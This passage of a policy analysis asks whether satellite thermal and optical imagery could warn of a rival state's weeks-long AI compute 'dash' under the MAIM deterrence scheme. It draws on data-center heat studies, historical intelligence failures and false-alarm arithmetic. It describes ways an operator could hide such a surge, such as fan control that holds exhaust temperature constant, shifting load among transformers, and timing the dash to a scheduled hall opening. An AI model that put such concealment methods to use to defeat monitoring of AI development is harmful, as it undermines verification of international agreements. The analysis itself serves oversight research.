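| Landsat 8 and 9 (United States) | 100 m | Every 8 days, mid-morning | On request only | About a day or more | 0.2 °C |
| ECOSTRESS (International Space Station) | 70 m | Every 3 to 5 days, at changing hours | Yes | One to several days | 0.4 °C |
| SDGSAT-1 (China) | 30 m | About every 11 days | Yes | Depends on the request | Up to 2 °C |
| HotSat-2 (SatVu, Britain) | 3.5 m | Every 2 to 4 days by estimate, if SatVu takes the order | Yes | Depends on the order | 2 °C |
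| VIIRS and Sentinel-3 | 375 m to 1 km | Daily or better | Yes | Hours | Under 0.02 °C |

The satellites that pass most often have pixels far too large to detect a fan deck. ECOSTRESS is the best free source for a single site. It is on the International Space Station, which passes over a place at a different hour each time, so some of its images are taken at night, when the sun does not interfere. The station's orbit prevents it from seeing much farther north than London, so it misses the data centers of northern Scandinavia. With Abilene's 40% chance of a clear sky, ECOSTRESS would give about three usable images in four weeks, and Landsat one or two.

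Landsat's standard temperature product also doesn't cover night images, because it depends on measurements of reflected sunlight. Arab and colleagues expect a reprocessing in the late 2020s to remove this dependence. Even daytime temperatures take most of a day to produce, because the software needs weather data that arrive about 18 hours after the image.

SDGSAT-1, launched in 2021, has 30-meter pixels, small enough that a compact fan deck could fill one. But many data centers have their chillers in long rows beside the hall. A row 10 meters wide fills only a third of a pixel, which reduces the signal to about 0.7 °C.

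With 3.5-meter pixels, dilution is no longer the main problem. HotSat-2, which SatVu launched on March 30, 2026, would cover the 1,000-square-meter deck with about 80 pixels, most of them containing only the deck. Its camera works at shorter infrared wavelengths, about 3 to 5 micrometers, which helps sharpen the image. Sunlight also contains these wavelengths, so daytime images mix reflected sunlight with heat, and night images are easier to interpret.

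SatVu has only recently had a working satellite again. Its first, HotSat-1, launched in summer 2023, and its camera later failed. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* reports that the company hopes eventually to image a place 20 times a day, but that would take a fleet. Developments Today's *A new thermal eye on global energy infrastructure* describes the HotSat-2 images that SatVu released on May 7, which show a refinery in Cuba, another at Jamnagar in India and a gas plant in Australia. SatVu interprets the Jamnagar image as evidence of reduced output. A refinery's activity is easier to judge than a data center's, however, because its furnaces run at hundreds of degrees and operators often cut output by shutting whole units.

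Several sharper public satellites are planned. Arab and colleagues list TRISHNA, a French and Indian mission, and the European Union's LSTM for the late 2020s, and Landsat 10 for the 2030s. TRISHNA and LSTM should have pixels of about 50 to 60 meters, which would raise the signal in the example to between 0.6 and 0.8 °C if the deck sat inside one pixel.

### What SatVu's data center image shows

The most direct evidence that satellites can detect activity at a data center comes from SatVu (2025), a company that sells the images. In December 2025, it published a HotSat-1 image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, in which rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards stand out from their surroundings. SatVu says the image clearly shows which parts of the site were active and which were dormant.

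SatVu's claim is plausible, because a building full of running machines is about 10 °C warmer at the fans than a building with none. But the announcement doesn't compare the image with meter readings or operator records, and a single image can't show how the site's heat changed over time. SatVu also describes the image as near-real-time, although the company had no working satellite when it published the image.

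A bitcoin mine is also simpler than an AI site, because its machines do the same calculation all day and usually run either at full power or not at all. An image that shows which halls are running gives an investor nearly all the information they would want. That doesn't show whether the same camera can distinguish an AI site at 75% utilization from one at 90%.

SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) tells investors that thermal images can reveal the day a data center starts work, often days or weeks before the owner announces it. It also promises monitoring "regardless of weather", which is wrong because clouds block the radiation a thermal camera needs. Each image covers a square four kilometers on a side, which is enough for most campuses, but a data center whose buildings are spread over 10 kilometers would need several images.

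### What heat studies of data centers have found

Environmental researchers have studied whether data centers warm the land around them. Their results show how much of a site's heat has been detectable in years of satellite images.

Marinoni, Lio’ and colleagues (2026), in *The data heat island effect*, reported the largest effect. They took a global record of surface temperatures from 2004 to 2024, with pixels of 500 meters, and a list of more than 11,000 data centers. They kept the 8,472 outside dense cities, and after removing outliers and gaps they had about 6,700 data points. For each site they removed the seasonal cycle and compared each month with the average of the months before it:

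Increase = temperature in the month − average temperature over the previous *k* months

Marinoni and colleagues found that the land was 2.07 °C warmer on average after a data center opened. The increase ranged from 0.3 °C to 9.1 °C, and it hardly changed when *k* went from one year to ten. They also reported a rise of 1 °C as far as 4.5 kilometers from the sites.

The fans could not have produced this directly, because a 1,000-square-meter deck fills 0.4% of a 500-meter pixel and would warm it by 0.04 °C. Most of the sites were also small, at around 10 to 20 megawatts, according to *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect* (Judge, 2026), an analysis for the data center advisory company Uptime Institute.

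A rough energy balance also rules out a site's exhaust air warming the ground by 1 °C out to 4.5 kilometers. A circle of that radius covers about 64 square kilometers, and ground that is 1 °C warmer radiates nearly 6 more watts per square meter, so the whole circle would radiate about 370 megawatts more. That is 18 to 37 times the entire output of a 10- to 20-megawatt site. The warmed air would radiate some of that heat back, but wind would also carry heat away.

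Judge suggests that concrete roofs and parking lots could explain the warming without any waste heat. The study by Marinoni and colleagues leaves room for this explanation because it compared each site with its own past and had no similar places without data centers as controls. But the study found a sudden jump in the month of opening, and roofs and pavement are in place months earlier. Waste heat should also rise gradually, since, as Judge notes, owners bring the servers up to power gradually. The jump may come more from the data or the opening dates than from a change on the ground.

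Jiawei Jing, of the Makuhari Development Corporation in Japan, designed a study that could separate the effect of data center buildings on surface temperature from the effect of their servers. It appeared in *Environmental Research Letters*, and Harper (2026) summarizes it for the journal's publisher in *New Study Challenges Data Heat Island Claims Around Hyperscale Data Centres*. Jing used 13 years of thermal images to compare 12 data centers near Tokyo, built between 2011 and 2025, with control sites by day and by night. In the daytime, surfaces became 1.8 to 2.2 °C cooler because the new roofs reflected more sunlight than the fields they replaced. At night, when the sun cannot mask waste heat, the change directly over the buildings was negligible, and the change across the whole cluster was under 0.3 °C.

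In Jing's checks in drier and more continental climates, night warming appeared during construction, before any servers were running, and resembled the warming around ordinary warehouses. Jing also calculates from an energy balance that the regional warming in earlier claims would require 6 to 43 times more heat than the sites can release.

HeadTopics' *New Study Debunks Data Center Heat Island Theory Amid AI Expansion Debate*, a strongly partisan account, reports that the strongest analysis found no statistically significant night warming at one building whose construction and operating periods were clearly separate. It also reports that the cluster warmed by about 0.20 °C, mostly early in the night, which Jing attributed mainly to pavement and walls releasing the day's heat.

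This result is discouraging for anyone trying to detect a dash, because Jing was looking for the heat of entire data centers and had years of images from before and after they opened. A dash in Case A would change that heat by only about a fifth, and the observer would have only a few weeks. The night result also suggests that the estimate of 1 °C for a 100-meter pixel is too high. The decks near Tokyo may have been smaller or cooler than in the example, or Jing's averages may have included more of the roof. Roofs can mislead an observer by day, since replacing a field with a pale roof changed the temperature ten times as much as the dash would.

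Researchers at Arizona State University, led by David Sailor, detected waste heat from data centers by measuring air temperature from cars rather than by satellite. Between June 18 and October 25, 2025, they drove fast, accurate thermometers around four data centers in the Phoenix area, ranging from a 36-megawatt building in Mesa to a 169-megawatt campus in Chandler. They used several cars to measure the air upwind and downwind of a site at the same time. The downwind air was 0.7 to 0.9 °C warmer on average and 2.2 °C warmer at most, and the effect reached about 500 meters beyond the edge of the site.

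The warming measured around Phoenix does not contradict Jing. Harper notes that in dry climates, air within a few hundred meters of concentrated vents can be warmer by less than 1 °C, which is close to the Phoenix average. Thermometers can measure this warming in the air, but satellites can't. The cars in the Arizona study took no measurements before the data centers existed, so some of the difference could come from warm roofs and pavement.

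Air temperature measurements would not solve the problem of Case A either, even if a state could drive a car past a rival's data center to take them. If the downwind air is 0.8 °C warmer on average, a 20% rise in load adds only 0.16 °C, and the warming varies with the wind.

### Reactors and cooling towers

Judging a site's activity from its heat was tested earlier in nuclear monitoring. Stanford HAI's *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring of Nuclear Weapons* (2024) describes an experiment in which analysts and students studied HotSat-1 images together with ordinary optical images and public information, and concluded that a dormant North Korean reactor was probably operating again. The account does not name the reactor, but North Korea's known reactors are all at Yongbyon.

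The analysts concluded only whether the reactor was running or shut down, and did not claim to have measured its power. A reactor that is shut down gives off a small fraction of the heat of a running one, so the contrast is large, and the analysts had other evidence to check their conclusion against.

A reactor can also be an easier target than a data center if it discharges warm water into a river or lake. Satellites measure water surface temperatures well, and Landsat's errors over water have about half the spread of those over land. An observer can use the area of the warm patch and the weather to estimate the heat discharged. Most data centers release their heat into the air and leave no such patch.

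Cooling towers are a closer comparison. Savannah River National Laboratory, which does nuclear research for the American government, and the Rochester Institute of Technology worked in the 2000s on getting the temperature inside a tower from a thermal image. They modeled how the shape of the fan opening and the moist plume above it distort the temperature that a camera records. A correct temperature is the first step toward estimating how much heat the tower gives off:

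Heat = air flow × (energy in each kilogram of air leaving − energy in each kilogram entering)

The air leaving a wet cooling tower is nearly saturated, so its temperature also determines how much water vapor it contains, and that vapor holds most of the energy. The outside temperature and humidity determine the energy of the air entering. If the outside air is at 20 °C with 50% humidity and the tower's air leaves at 30 °C, each kilogram carries away about 61 kilojoules. At 31 °C, it carries away about 66, so a one-degree error in the exit temperature changes the estimated heat by about 9%.

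By that arithmetic, a good thermal image could detect a 20% rise in heat from a tower with constant air flow, because the exit temperature would rise by more than 2 °C. But the image doesn't show how much air the fans are moving, and a 20% error in air flow changes the heat estimate by 20%. In addition, a 5.5-meter fan like those at Google's Omaha site is less than two HotSat pixels wide, so most pixels that touch it also include the surrounding deck.

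### "In use" and "20% busier"

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that thermal images could reveal whether a data center is in use, and this holds for Case B, at least with sharp images. A building that starts from cold warms its fan deck by about 10 °C across some 80 HotSat pixels, while its idle neighbors stay cool in the same image, so one clear night image should be enough. With Landsat or ECOSTRESS, the same start-up warms a pixel by only 1 or 2 °C, so an observer would want several images and a good record of how the site normally looks.

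Even a sharp image can make a building full of idle servers look busy. Idle servers still draw about 12% of their rated power, and if the operator slows the fans to match, the exhaust stays warm. A few warm units in a row of cold ones are a better sign of an idle building than the temperature of any one unit.

Thermal images are also useful in Case C. An optical image shows that gas turbines stand in a yard but not whether they are running. A simple gas turbine's exhaust is around 500 °C, which makes the metal around the stack far hotter than anything else outside, so a HotSat image should show which turbines are running. This would have helped at Colossus, where the aerial photographs alone could not show how many turbines were in use.

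Case A is much harder. The same *Mechanisms* report predicts that a state would struggle to tell what chips are doing from their power use if a well-resourced owner wanted to conceal it. A thermal satellite gives a far poorer reading than a power meter. At 3.5-meter resolution, a 20% rise produces a signal of at most 2 °C, and fan control can eliminate it.

Taking many images does not solve that problem. Suppose weather and fan speed make the deck's temperature vary by 3 °C from night to night. An observer with a long baseline would need about nine clear images during the four-week dash to reduce the uncertainty to 1 °C, half of the signal. One satellite is unlikely to provide that many, though a larger fleet might. But averaging only reduces errors that go both ways. If the fans always speed up when the load rises, the average of a hundred images will still show no change. An owner could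 ensure this by programming the fans to keep the exhaust at a constant temperature.

Transformers may be a better place to look, because operators adjust their cooling less finely. The heat lost in a transformer's windings grows with the square of the current, so a 20% rise in load increases it by 44%. For a transformer running at less than half its rating, with oil about 20 °C warmer than the air, standard engineering formulas put the extra warming at roughly 3 °C. A large transformer covers about 50 square meters, or four HotSat pixels. In a 100-meter pixel, the same warming would average less than 0.02 °C. Transformers also take hours to warm up, which smooths out short bursts of activity.

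Transformers present obstacles too: some have fans that switch on at a set temperature, an owner could share the load among spare units, and some substations are indoors. SatVu says that its images reveal which substations are under load, but neither of its data center announcements compares a transformer's temperature with a meter reading at different loads. That test would cost only a few dozen images at a cooperative site, and it would be the most useful experiment for deciding whether satellites could detect Case A at all.

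## From an image to an analyst's judgment

A usable image gives no warning until someone notices what has changed in it and persuades a government that the change matters. The turnaround has six stages:

1. Downlink and processing. The satellite sends its data to a ground station, and software turns them into a picture.
2. Delivery. The operator passes the picture to the customer.
3. First reading. An analyst or a program looks at it.
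4. Comparison with the baseline. The analyst works out whether what the picture shows is unusual for that site.
5. Confirmation. A second source, such as another satellite or an informant, supports the reading or contradicts it.
6. Acceptance. The people who would have to act come to believe the judgment.

Operators' advertised times cover only the first two stages. BlackSky reports an average of about 90 minutes and Copernicus says it normally needs a few hours, but both figures are for ordinary conditions. A hold like Planet's in the Gulf can stretch delivery to two weeks. The best records of the other stages come from governments that later declassified documents about their own crises.

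### October 1962: two days from the flight to the president

On October 14, 1962, an American U-2 spy plane photographed western Cuba. The times below come from memoranda in the CIA's *Crisis*, a collection of declassified documents. Most are from an account that Ray Cline, the agency's deputy director for intelligence, wrote less than two weeks later.

| Stage | What happened | Time |
|---|---|---|
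| Processing and delivery | The film went back to the United States, through developing and on to the interpreters | About 24 hours, including the first scan |
| First reading | Interpreters told Cline they had found a missile base | About 5:30 p.m., October 15 |
| Comparison | Analysts agreed on the probable types of missile | About 9:30 p.m. |
| Acceptance | Cline phoned the president's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy | About 10 p.m. |
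| Acceptance | Cline briefed Bundy in person | After 8:30 a.m., October 16 |
| Acceptance | President Kennedy met his advisers | 11:45 a.m. |

About 18 hours passed between the interpreters' finding and the president's meeting, and the written report was held overnight for more than ten of them. Cline had at first planned to leave even the phone calls until morning. He could only hint at the news over an unsecured line, and Roger Hilsman at the State Department took some time to understand that he meant missiles, not aircraft. A government today could save most of those hours with secure phones and a night shift.

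The analysis took only about four hours, because the interpreters knew what they were looking for. In *Photo Interpreters Recall Cuban Missile Crisis*, an interpreter named DiRenzo describes long, canvas-covered objects that could have been almost anything to a layman. No missiles were visible, but the trailers under the canvas were about 67 feet long, or 80 with the tow bar, which matched the trailers the Soviet Union used to move two known types of missile. The analysts could not tell which type was present, and only the one with the longer range, 1,100 nautical miles rather than 700, could reach Washington.

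A few weeks earlier, analysts had taken longer to assess a missile that U-2s photographed at Banes, in eastern Cuba. Nothing like it appeared in earlier photographs, and they needed further information and study to work out its range.

The interpreters also already knew what to look for, so no one had to argue over whether the pictures deserved attention when they arrived. Weeks earlier, the president had given Cline direct orders about the possibility of offensive weapons in Cuba. Cline had then told the photographic center to report any such weapon to him as soon as its analysts identified the type. John McCone, the CIA's director, later wrote that he had predicted the missiles in at least a dozen reports since August.

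Even so, there was some doubt about the finding. Arthur Lundahl, the head of the photographic center, checked his staff's reading himself, and Defense Media Network quotes him telling them that if they were right, "we are sitting on the biggest story of our time". On October 17, two senior officials wondered whether the whole site might be a mock-up meant to provoke the United States, but their colleagues did not support the idea. By then the president had authorized as many U-2 flights as were needed for a full picture of the island, and Lundahl was reporting on further missions by October 18 and 19. Analysts could not find any store of nuclear warheads in the photographs, which left one important question open.

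According to *The Cuban Missile*, the first of these missiles reached the port of Mariel on September 15, but bad weather and bureaucratic delay held up the decisive flight until October 14, 29 days later.

### May 1998: images that analysts read too late

India tested nuclear weapons underground on May 11 and 13, 1998, at Pokhran, a desert site that American satellites had watched for years. Analysts knew where to look, as they would for a change at a known data center. A satellite photographed the final preparations hours before the first blast, but the American government had no warning.

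Accounts of the last hours before India's nuclear test conflict. In *How Did CIA Miss Nuclear Blasts?*, CBS News relayed a *Washington Post* report that a satellite recorded clear evidence at midnight, six hours before the test, but that none of the analysts who followed India's nuclear program were on duty and they saw the images only when they came to work on Monday. Two weeks later, Rediff's *Why the CIA failed to detect plans for Pokhran* (1998) summarized a fuller report from the same newspaper, in which an analyst saw shortly after 3 a.m. that crews were removing fences, but experienced officers took nearly five hours to arrive and review the image. The Nuclear Weapon Archive website also describes an analyst who noticed the activity in time and was waiting for someone to review it.

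The first version puts the failure at the first reading, and the other two put it at confirmation. The later accounts are probably closer to the truth, because reporters had more time to check them. In all three versions, an organization that normally took until the next working morning to assess an image could not use one that left it six hours to act.

There had been an earlier chance to notice, since Rediff mentions satellite evidence of bulldozers near the site on May 8, three days before the test. But Associated Press (1998) reported that week that no India analyst was on alert, because recent pictures had otherwise looked normal. John Pike of the Federation of American Scientists told the AP that the satellites took many more pictures than analysts promptly read.

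David Jeremiah, a retired admiral, reviewed the failure at the request of the CIA's director. His report stayed secret, but he presented its main findings on June 2, 1998. *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* (Best, 1998), a report for Congress, quotes him as saying there was "an awful lot of stuff on the cutting room floor" at the end of each day. Jeremiah wanted more analysts, better tools for searching images and outside experts who would challenge the prevailing view. Best adds that agencies find it easier to justify spending on collecting data than on people to analyze it.

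Jeremiah also had ten analysts go back over the images for about five days. With hindsight, they could piece together signs of a coming test. But similar activity had gone on at Pokhran for much of the decade, so analysts at the time had to judge whether the last few days were unusual. Frequent past activity at a site can make a real change nearly as hard to detect as it would be with no baseline.

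### What the analysts had seen in 1995

American analysts had seen India preparing a test at the same site two and a half years earlier, in late 1995. That December, Ambassador Frank Wisner showed a satellite photograph to an aide of India's prime minister. India did not test. Burr (2013) published emails from officials at the American arms control agency who followed the site almost day by day. On December 12 they discussed cables that someone had rearranged, probably for instruments that would go down the test shaft. On December 13 one thick cable had become two thinner ones. On December 15 an official called the matter "as clear as mud". The cables looked different again, perhaps only because the satellite had photographed them from another angle.

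These emails show how difficult the comparison stage is, even with frequent, sharp images and a specific question. A change of viewing angle can look like a change on the ground. The analysts also noticed what was probably a satellite television truck, whose dish could have been for the crew's entertainment or for encrypted messages.

Political analysis settled the matter in the end. In January 1996 the State Department's intelligence bureau judged a test unlikely, reasoning that it would be typical of Prime Minister Narasimha Rao to let his scientists prepare for one without authorizing it. The images correctly showed the preparations, but they could not show whether Rao had decided to test.

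The episode may have taught India what American satellites could see, as Best notes, which would have made preparations for the 1998 tests harder to spot. According to the Associated Press, American officials later concluded that India had stopped suspicious work whenever the satellites passed. The CIA's director told lawmakers that India had also chosen a season of sandstorms, which hid the site and covered tire tracks. Geospatial World, a trade publication, adds that infrared sensors cannot easily pick out activity against the desert's daytime heat but can detect even a small amount on a winter night, which it says probably helped in December 1995.

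Richelson (2006), in *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb*, suggests that India's retreat from testing in 1995 also helped convince analysts that no test would follow, even though the party that won the 1998 election had promised to add nuclear weapons to India's arsenal. Analysts, according to Best, generally tend to discount actions that seem irrational to them. If a rival government decided on a dash, they would be inclined to explain it away because the step would be drastic and expensive.

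India's first nuclear test, in May 1974, had also come as a surprise, and Richelson finds the official explanations for that failure and the one in 1998 strikingly similar. The post-mortem on the 1974 failure, published by the National Security Archive (2011), found "no sense of urgency" and a decline in analysis over the 20 months before the test. It also found that analysts had specifically requested satellite photographs and then never asked the interpreters to study them.

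### Why a data center is harder to read

Public researchers on data centers have been slower than either government. The Federation of American Scientists used an image of Colossus from October 19, 2025 in a report that also refers to the Federation's December 2025 guide, so the report came out at least six weeks after the image was taken. That is longer than a dash. Most of that time presumably went into research, writing and editing, so the gap doesn't measure how fast an analyst could read the image. Still, the delay means a government could not rely on independent researchers to do the watching.

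Even a government with analysts working overnight would find the images harder to interpret than in 1962, when interpreters had the dimensions of a Soviet missile trailer. There is no agreed signature of a dash because there is no confirmed example to photograph. The Federation of American Scientists calls the outdoor features of data centers "highly variable" and treats its own descriptions of them as guidelines. These can help an analyst recognize a chiller or a substation, but, as with a truck at Pokhran, recognizing the equipment doesn't tell the analyst what the site is about to do.

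Analysts also have little baseline to compare new images with. The Federation notes that its assessment of the benefits and limits of using satellite images to follow data centers was the first public one. At Pokhran, analysts had years of images of one site and still could not agree on what the cables meant. Horinger is far busier, and its public record is much shorter. A government could build a better baseline by ordering regular images before it suspected anything, but it would need to start a year early to learn how the site looks in each season.

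Most changes at a data center could also have ordinary causes. The table lists the ones an analyst would need to rule out, and evidence from outside the images that could help.

| Change in the images | Ordinary cause | Outside evidence that could help |
|---|---|---|
| New gas turbines in the yard | The grid connection is late | Permits, notices from the power company |
| Fans start at an idle building | A hall opens on schedule | Announced opening dates, earlier construction images |
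| Backup generators run for days | A long power failure | Outage reports |
| Fan decks look warmer | Hot weather, or slower fans | Weather records, neighboring buildings |
| New fence or checkpoint | Protests or theft | Local news |

The right-hand column is much easier to fill in for Tennessee than for Inner Mongolia. It can mislead even in America, where the Federation found that company announcements, permits and official timelines did not always match what satellites showed. An ordinary cause also doesn't rule out a dash. An owner could schedule one for the month a new hall was already due to open, and the announcement, the permit and the images would all agree.

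Analysts watching a data center usually have to work out whether anything alarming has happened, whereas the main uncertainty for the analysts in 1962 was which of two alarming missiles they had found.

### How many false alarms to expect

A simple calculation shows what this does to the value of an alarm. Suppose that a government checks 75 sites once a week, and that on 5% of the checks an ordinary change sets off an alarm:

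75 × 0.05 = 3.75 false alarms a week, or about 195 a year

Suppose also that each site has a 1 in 5,000 chance of starting a dash in any given week, and that a check catches a dash 60% of the time. These numbers are illustrative. The assumed rate of dashes is probably much too high, because it means that one of the 75 sites starts a dash about every 15 months.

An alarm raises the odds of a dash by the ratio of how often alarms occur with a dash and without one:

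Odds after an alarm = odds before × (0.60 ÷ 0.05) = (1 ÷ 4,999) × 12 ≈ 0.0024

The chance that the alarm marks a real dash is therefore about 0.24%. The alarm made a dash twelve times as likely, but a dash was so unlikely beforehand that the alarm is still almost certainly false. A second alarm, if independent of the first, would multiply the odds by 12 again and raise the chance to 2.8%. A third would raise it to about 26%.

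A government that threatens to sabotage data centers would want much more certainty than that. For a single alarm to have an even chance of being real, with 60% of dashes still caught, analysts would have to cut false alarms to about one in 8,300 checks. Across 75 sites, that is less than one false alarm every two years. Of the methods in the previous sections, only counting large new machines in an open yard might come close, and it would detect the machines but not their purpose.

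The government's prior beliefs matter as much as the image. If an intercepted message suggested that a rival had decided on a dash, and this raised the chance at a given site to one in 50, the same single alarm would raise it further, to about 20%. The 1962 analysts were in a similar position, since the president had already asked about such weapons and other reports pointed to western Cuba. In 1998 the prior belief pointed the other way, and the bulldozers of May 8 raised no alarm.

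### Why a second alarm adds less than the first

Multiplying by 12 for every alarm assumes that errors in different looks are independent, but errors in weekly looks at the same site seldom are. If a hall that opened on schedule sets off an alarm this week, it will set off another next week because it will still be open. A heat wave can last through two or three checks, and summer through a dozen. A satellite that returns on the same track records the same misleading shadow each time.

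Suppose a false alarm has a 50% chance of being followed by another the next week, because its cause is still there, and an alarm during a dash has a 90% chance, because the dash is still under way. The second alarm then multiplies the odds of a dash by only 0.90 ÷ 0.50 = 1.8.

| Alarms in successive weeks | Chance of a dash if the alarms are independent | Chance of a dash if causes last |
|---|---|---|
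| 1 | 0.24% | 0.24% |
| 2 | 2.8% | 0.43% |
| 3 | 26% | 0.77% |
| 4 | 81% | 1.4% |

If the cause of a false alarm lasts from week to week, the government would still be about 99% sure that nothing was wrong after a month of alarms at every weekly look. An analyst who treated the looks as independent would report an 81% chance that something was wrong, based on the same images. Waiting for three or four weekly looks would also take up most of a short dash.

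Repeated looks can also miss the same dash. The 60% figure could mean that each weekly look has an independent 60% chance of catching any dash, in which case four looks would miss only 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%, of dashes. But it could also mean that satellites always catch the 60% of dashes that involve new equipment or a new hall, and never catch the 40% in which the owner reassigns busy chips. In that case, satellites would miss 40% of dashes no matter how many times they looked.

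It is therefore better to seek a different kind of evidence than another image of the same kind. Suppose a second source, such as a human informant, would report a real dash 60% of the time and wrongly report one 1% of the time when there is none, for reasons unrelated to weather or construction. One satellite alarm and one such report together multiply the odds by 12 × 60 = 720, which raises the chance of a dash to about 13%. That is about 17 times the chance after three satellite alarms when the causes of false alarms persist from one image to the next.

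Images from different satellites are only partly independent evidence. A radar image taken at night isn't affected by the sunlight shadows that can confuse an optical image, so it can rule out that an apparent new turbine is just a shadow. But if the turbines are there because the grid connection is late, optical, radar and thermal images will all confirm them, and an analyst who takes them as a sign of a dash will still be wrong. Agreement among satellites is good evidence that the analyst has described the change correctly, but weak evidence about its purpose.

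### What software can shorten

Software can speed up the first reading and part of the comparison. A program that compares every new image with the previous ones can run at night and on weekends, and it would have removed the backlog that Jeremiah described. If one had flagged the missing fences at Pokhran, the first reading would have taken minutes, but someone would still have had to wake the experienced officers.

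*A Framework for Automated Multi-Source Satellite Data Analytics and LLM-Based Report Generation* (Alhammadi and Al Jawarneh, 2026) measures part of this saving for thermal images. Its tool turns raw data from the Landsat satellites into a map of surface temperature. The tool takes just under four minutes for one scene, while a person working through the steps in ordinary mapping software takes about 11 and a half. Five scenes took the tool 11 minutes and 16 seconds. At the one-scene rate, five would take almost 58 minutes by hand, though a practiced analyst might get faster after the first.

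Checking 75 sites a week, each in its own scene, would take more than 14 hours by hand and about three hours with the tool at its five-scene pace. That would save a small team useful time, but it would hardly change the turnaround for any one site, because 11 minutes is trivial compared with a wait of days for a clear pass.

The tool also has gaps that matter at a data center. It has no step for removing clouds, which Alhammadi and Al Jawarneh leave to future work, so a cloud over the site would appear on the map as cold ground. It also estimates emissivity from the amount of vegetation:

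Emissivity = 0.986 + 0.004 × share of vegetation

The resulting emissivity always lies between 0.986 and 0.990, whatever the ground is made of, but painted metal has an emissivity closer to 0.95. In the tool's temperature equation, that difference would make a metal surface at around 27 °C appear more than 2 °C too cool. As with Landsat's standard product, the error matters most where a new metal roof has replaced bare soil.

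The tool can also send its results to a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, which writes a short report. The model receives only the lowest, highest and average temperature of the scene, a measure of their spread, and labels such as the scene's name and resolution, not the map itself. A Landsat scene covers more than 30,000 square kilometers, or over three million of the 100-meter thermal pixels. If a dash warmed one of those pixels by 0.2 °C, the average would rise by less than a ten-millionth of a degree. The highest temperature would change only if the data center were the hottest place in the scene. Otherwise, the report would be the same with or without the dash.

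A program that examined the images themselves could do better, but its faster first readings could lengthen the queue for the comparison stage unless the error rate also fell. If it checked the 75 sites every day instead of every week, with the same 5% rate of false alarms, it would produce about 26 false alarms a week. If each one took an analyst four hours to resolve, as long as the 1962 team needed to agree on its report, they would take 105 hours a week, enough work for almost three full-time analysts.

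Software can help with some of those comparisons. It can correct for the satellite's viewing angle, look up the weather, and find the last ten images of the same yard. It could also search permits and local news for an ordinary explanation. That leaves questions like the one the State Department answered in January 1996, about what a particular leader was likely to authorize. An image contains very little of the evidence for that. Officials would also have to trust the software's answer, whereas those who suspected a mock-up in 1962 could question trained interpreters in person.

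Before relying on a program, an agency could measure the false-alarm rate by running the software over a past year of weekly images of 75 sites (3,900 site-weeks) and treating every alarm as false. At a true rate of 5%, it would get about 195 alarms, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly half a percentage point if the alarms were independent. It would also learn how often one false alarm follows another.

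It could not measure the 60% in the same way, because the archive contains no known dash. The closest substitutes are events with known dates, such as a hall opening or a turbine delivery. Tests on these would show how well the software detects new equipment and new activity, but would give no estimate for a dash on chips that were already busy.

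## Whether the warning would come before the dash ends

Suppose that an owner starts a 42-day dash by switching on a building that had stood idle (Case B), at a site that a rival state already watches. How much warning the rival gets depends on the day on which its analysts reach a judgment:

Day of judgment = days until the change is visible + looks needed × (interval between passes ÷ chance of a clear view) + turnaround

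### A 42-day dash in Case B

This estimate assumes that the change becomes visible after 3 days, because crews bring a building up to power gradually. It also assumes that the analyst needs three usable satellite observations, one to raise the suspicion and two to rule out a short equipment test. Delivery and judgment take another 2 days, about as long as U.S. officials needed during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962.

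With a pass every 4 days and a 40% chance of clear sky, the observer gets one usable look every 10 days on average:

3 + 3 × 10 + 2 = day 35

That leaves 7 days of warning. With daily passes, a usable look comes every 2.5 days:

3 + 3 × 2.5 + 2 = 12.5, or about day 13

That leaves about 29 days. Two customers of the same satellite company could be in these two positions if one has top priority and the other gets only one daily pass in four.

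The table changes one assumption at a time and rounds up to whole days.

| Change to the example | Passes every 4 days | Daily passes |
|---|---|---|
| None | Day 35, 7 days left | Day 13, 29 days left |
| One usable look is enough | Day 15, 27 days left | Day 8, 34 days left |
| Clear view 25% of the time, as in Northern Virginia | Day 53, too late | Day 17, 25 days left |
| Clear view 10% of the time, as in Guiyang in January | Day 125, too late | Day 35, 7 days left |
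| Change visible only after 14 days | Day 46, too late | Day 24, 18 days left |
| Operator holds images for 14 days | Day 49, too late | Day 27, 15 days left |
| Dash lasts 28 days | Day 35, too late | Day 13, 15 days left |

Daily passes give some warning in every row. Passes every 4 days give a useful amount only if a single look is enough.

These are averages, and an observer can be unlucky. If a satellite passes every four days and the first pass comes two days after the change shows, nine passes fall early enough to produce a judgment before the dash ends. The chance that at least three of them are clear is about 77%, so almost one time in four the dash would end before any judgment. A government that needs two weeks to decide and act has only six usable passes, and its chance of at least three clear ones falls to 46%. With daily passes, that chance is above 99%. Cloudy days that come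 in runs would lower all these figures, especially those for daily passes.

Passes more frequent than daily would help much less. Even with a clear image available at every moment, the judgment would come on day 5, because the change takes 3 days to become visible and the turnaround takes 2 more.

The length of the dash matters more than anything else in the calculation. Even with daily satellite passes, the judgment would come too late for a 10-day dash. With passes every 4 days, a 180-day dash would leave 145 days of warning.

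### Why more passes may not help in Case A

In Case A, where busy chips change their work, an observer has only heat to go on, and three looks may be far too few. The number needed depends on how large the signal is compared with the normal variation from night to night:

Looks needed = (2 × normal variation ÷ signal)²

For the 2 °C signal and 3 °C variation in the earlier thermal example, that gives nine looks. If the sky is clear 40% of the time, a satellite that passes every 3 days, roughly HotSat-2's estimated pace, would need 68 days to collect them. A fleet with daily passes could collect them in 23 days, before a 42-day dash ends.

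If the fans speed up enough to halve the signal, the observer needs 36 looks, which take 90 days even with daily passes. If the signal falls to a quarter, the observer needs 144 looks, which take about a year.

If a new fan setting or a change of season could shift the deck's temperature by 1 °C for the whole dash, then a signal of 0.5 °C is below the detection limit. Even a thousand images would not separate it from the drift, so adding satellites would not help the observer reach a judgment.

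### What the deterrence argument needs to be true

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the deterrence scheme in which they expect states to sabotage any rival that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They think a very large AI project is easy to observe by satellite, but they also count on espionage and want inspections.

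For satellites to give warning of a weeks-long dash, though, five claims have to hold together:

1. The sites are known.
2. A dash changes them visibly.
3. Observers see the change in time.
4. Analysts read it correctly.
5. Enough time remains to act.

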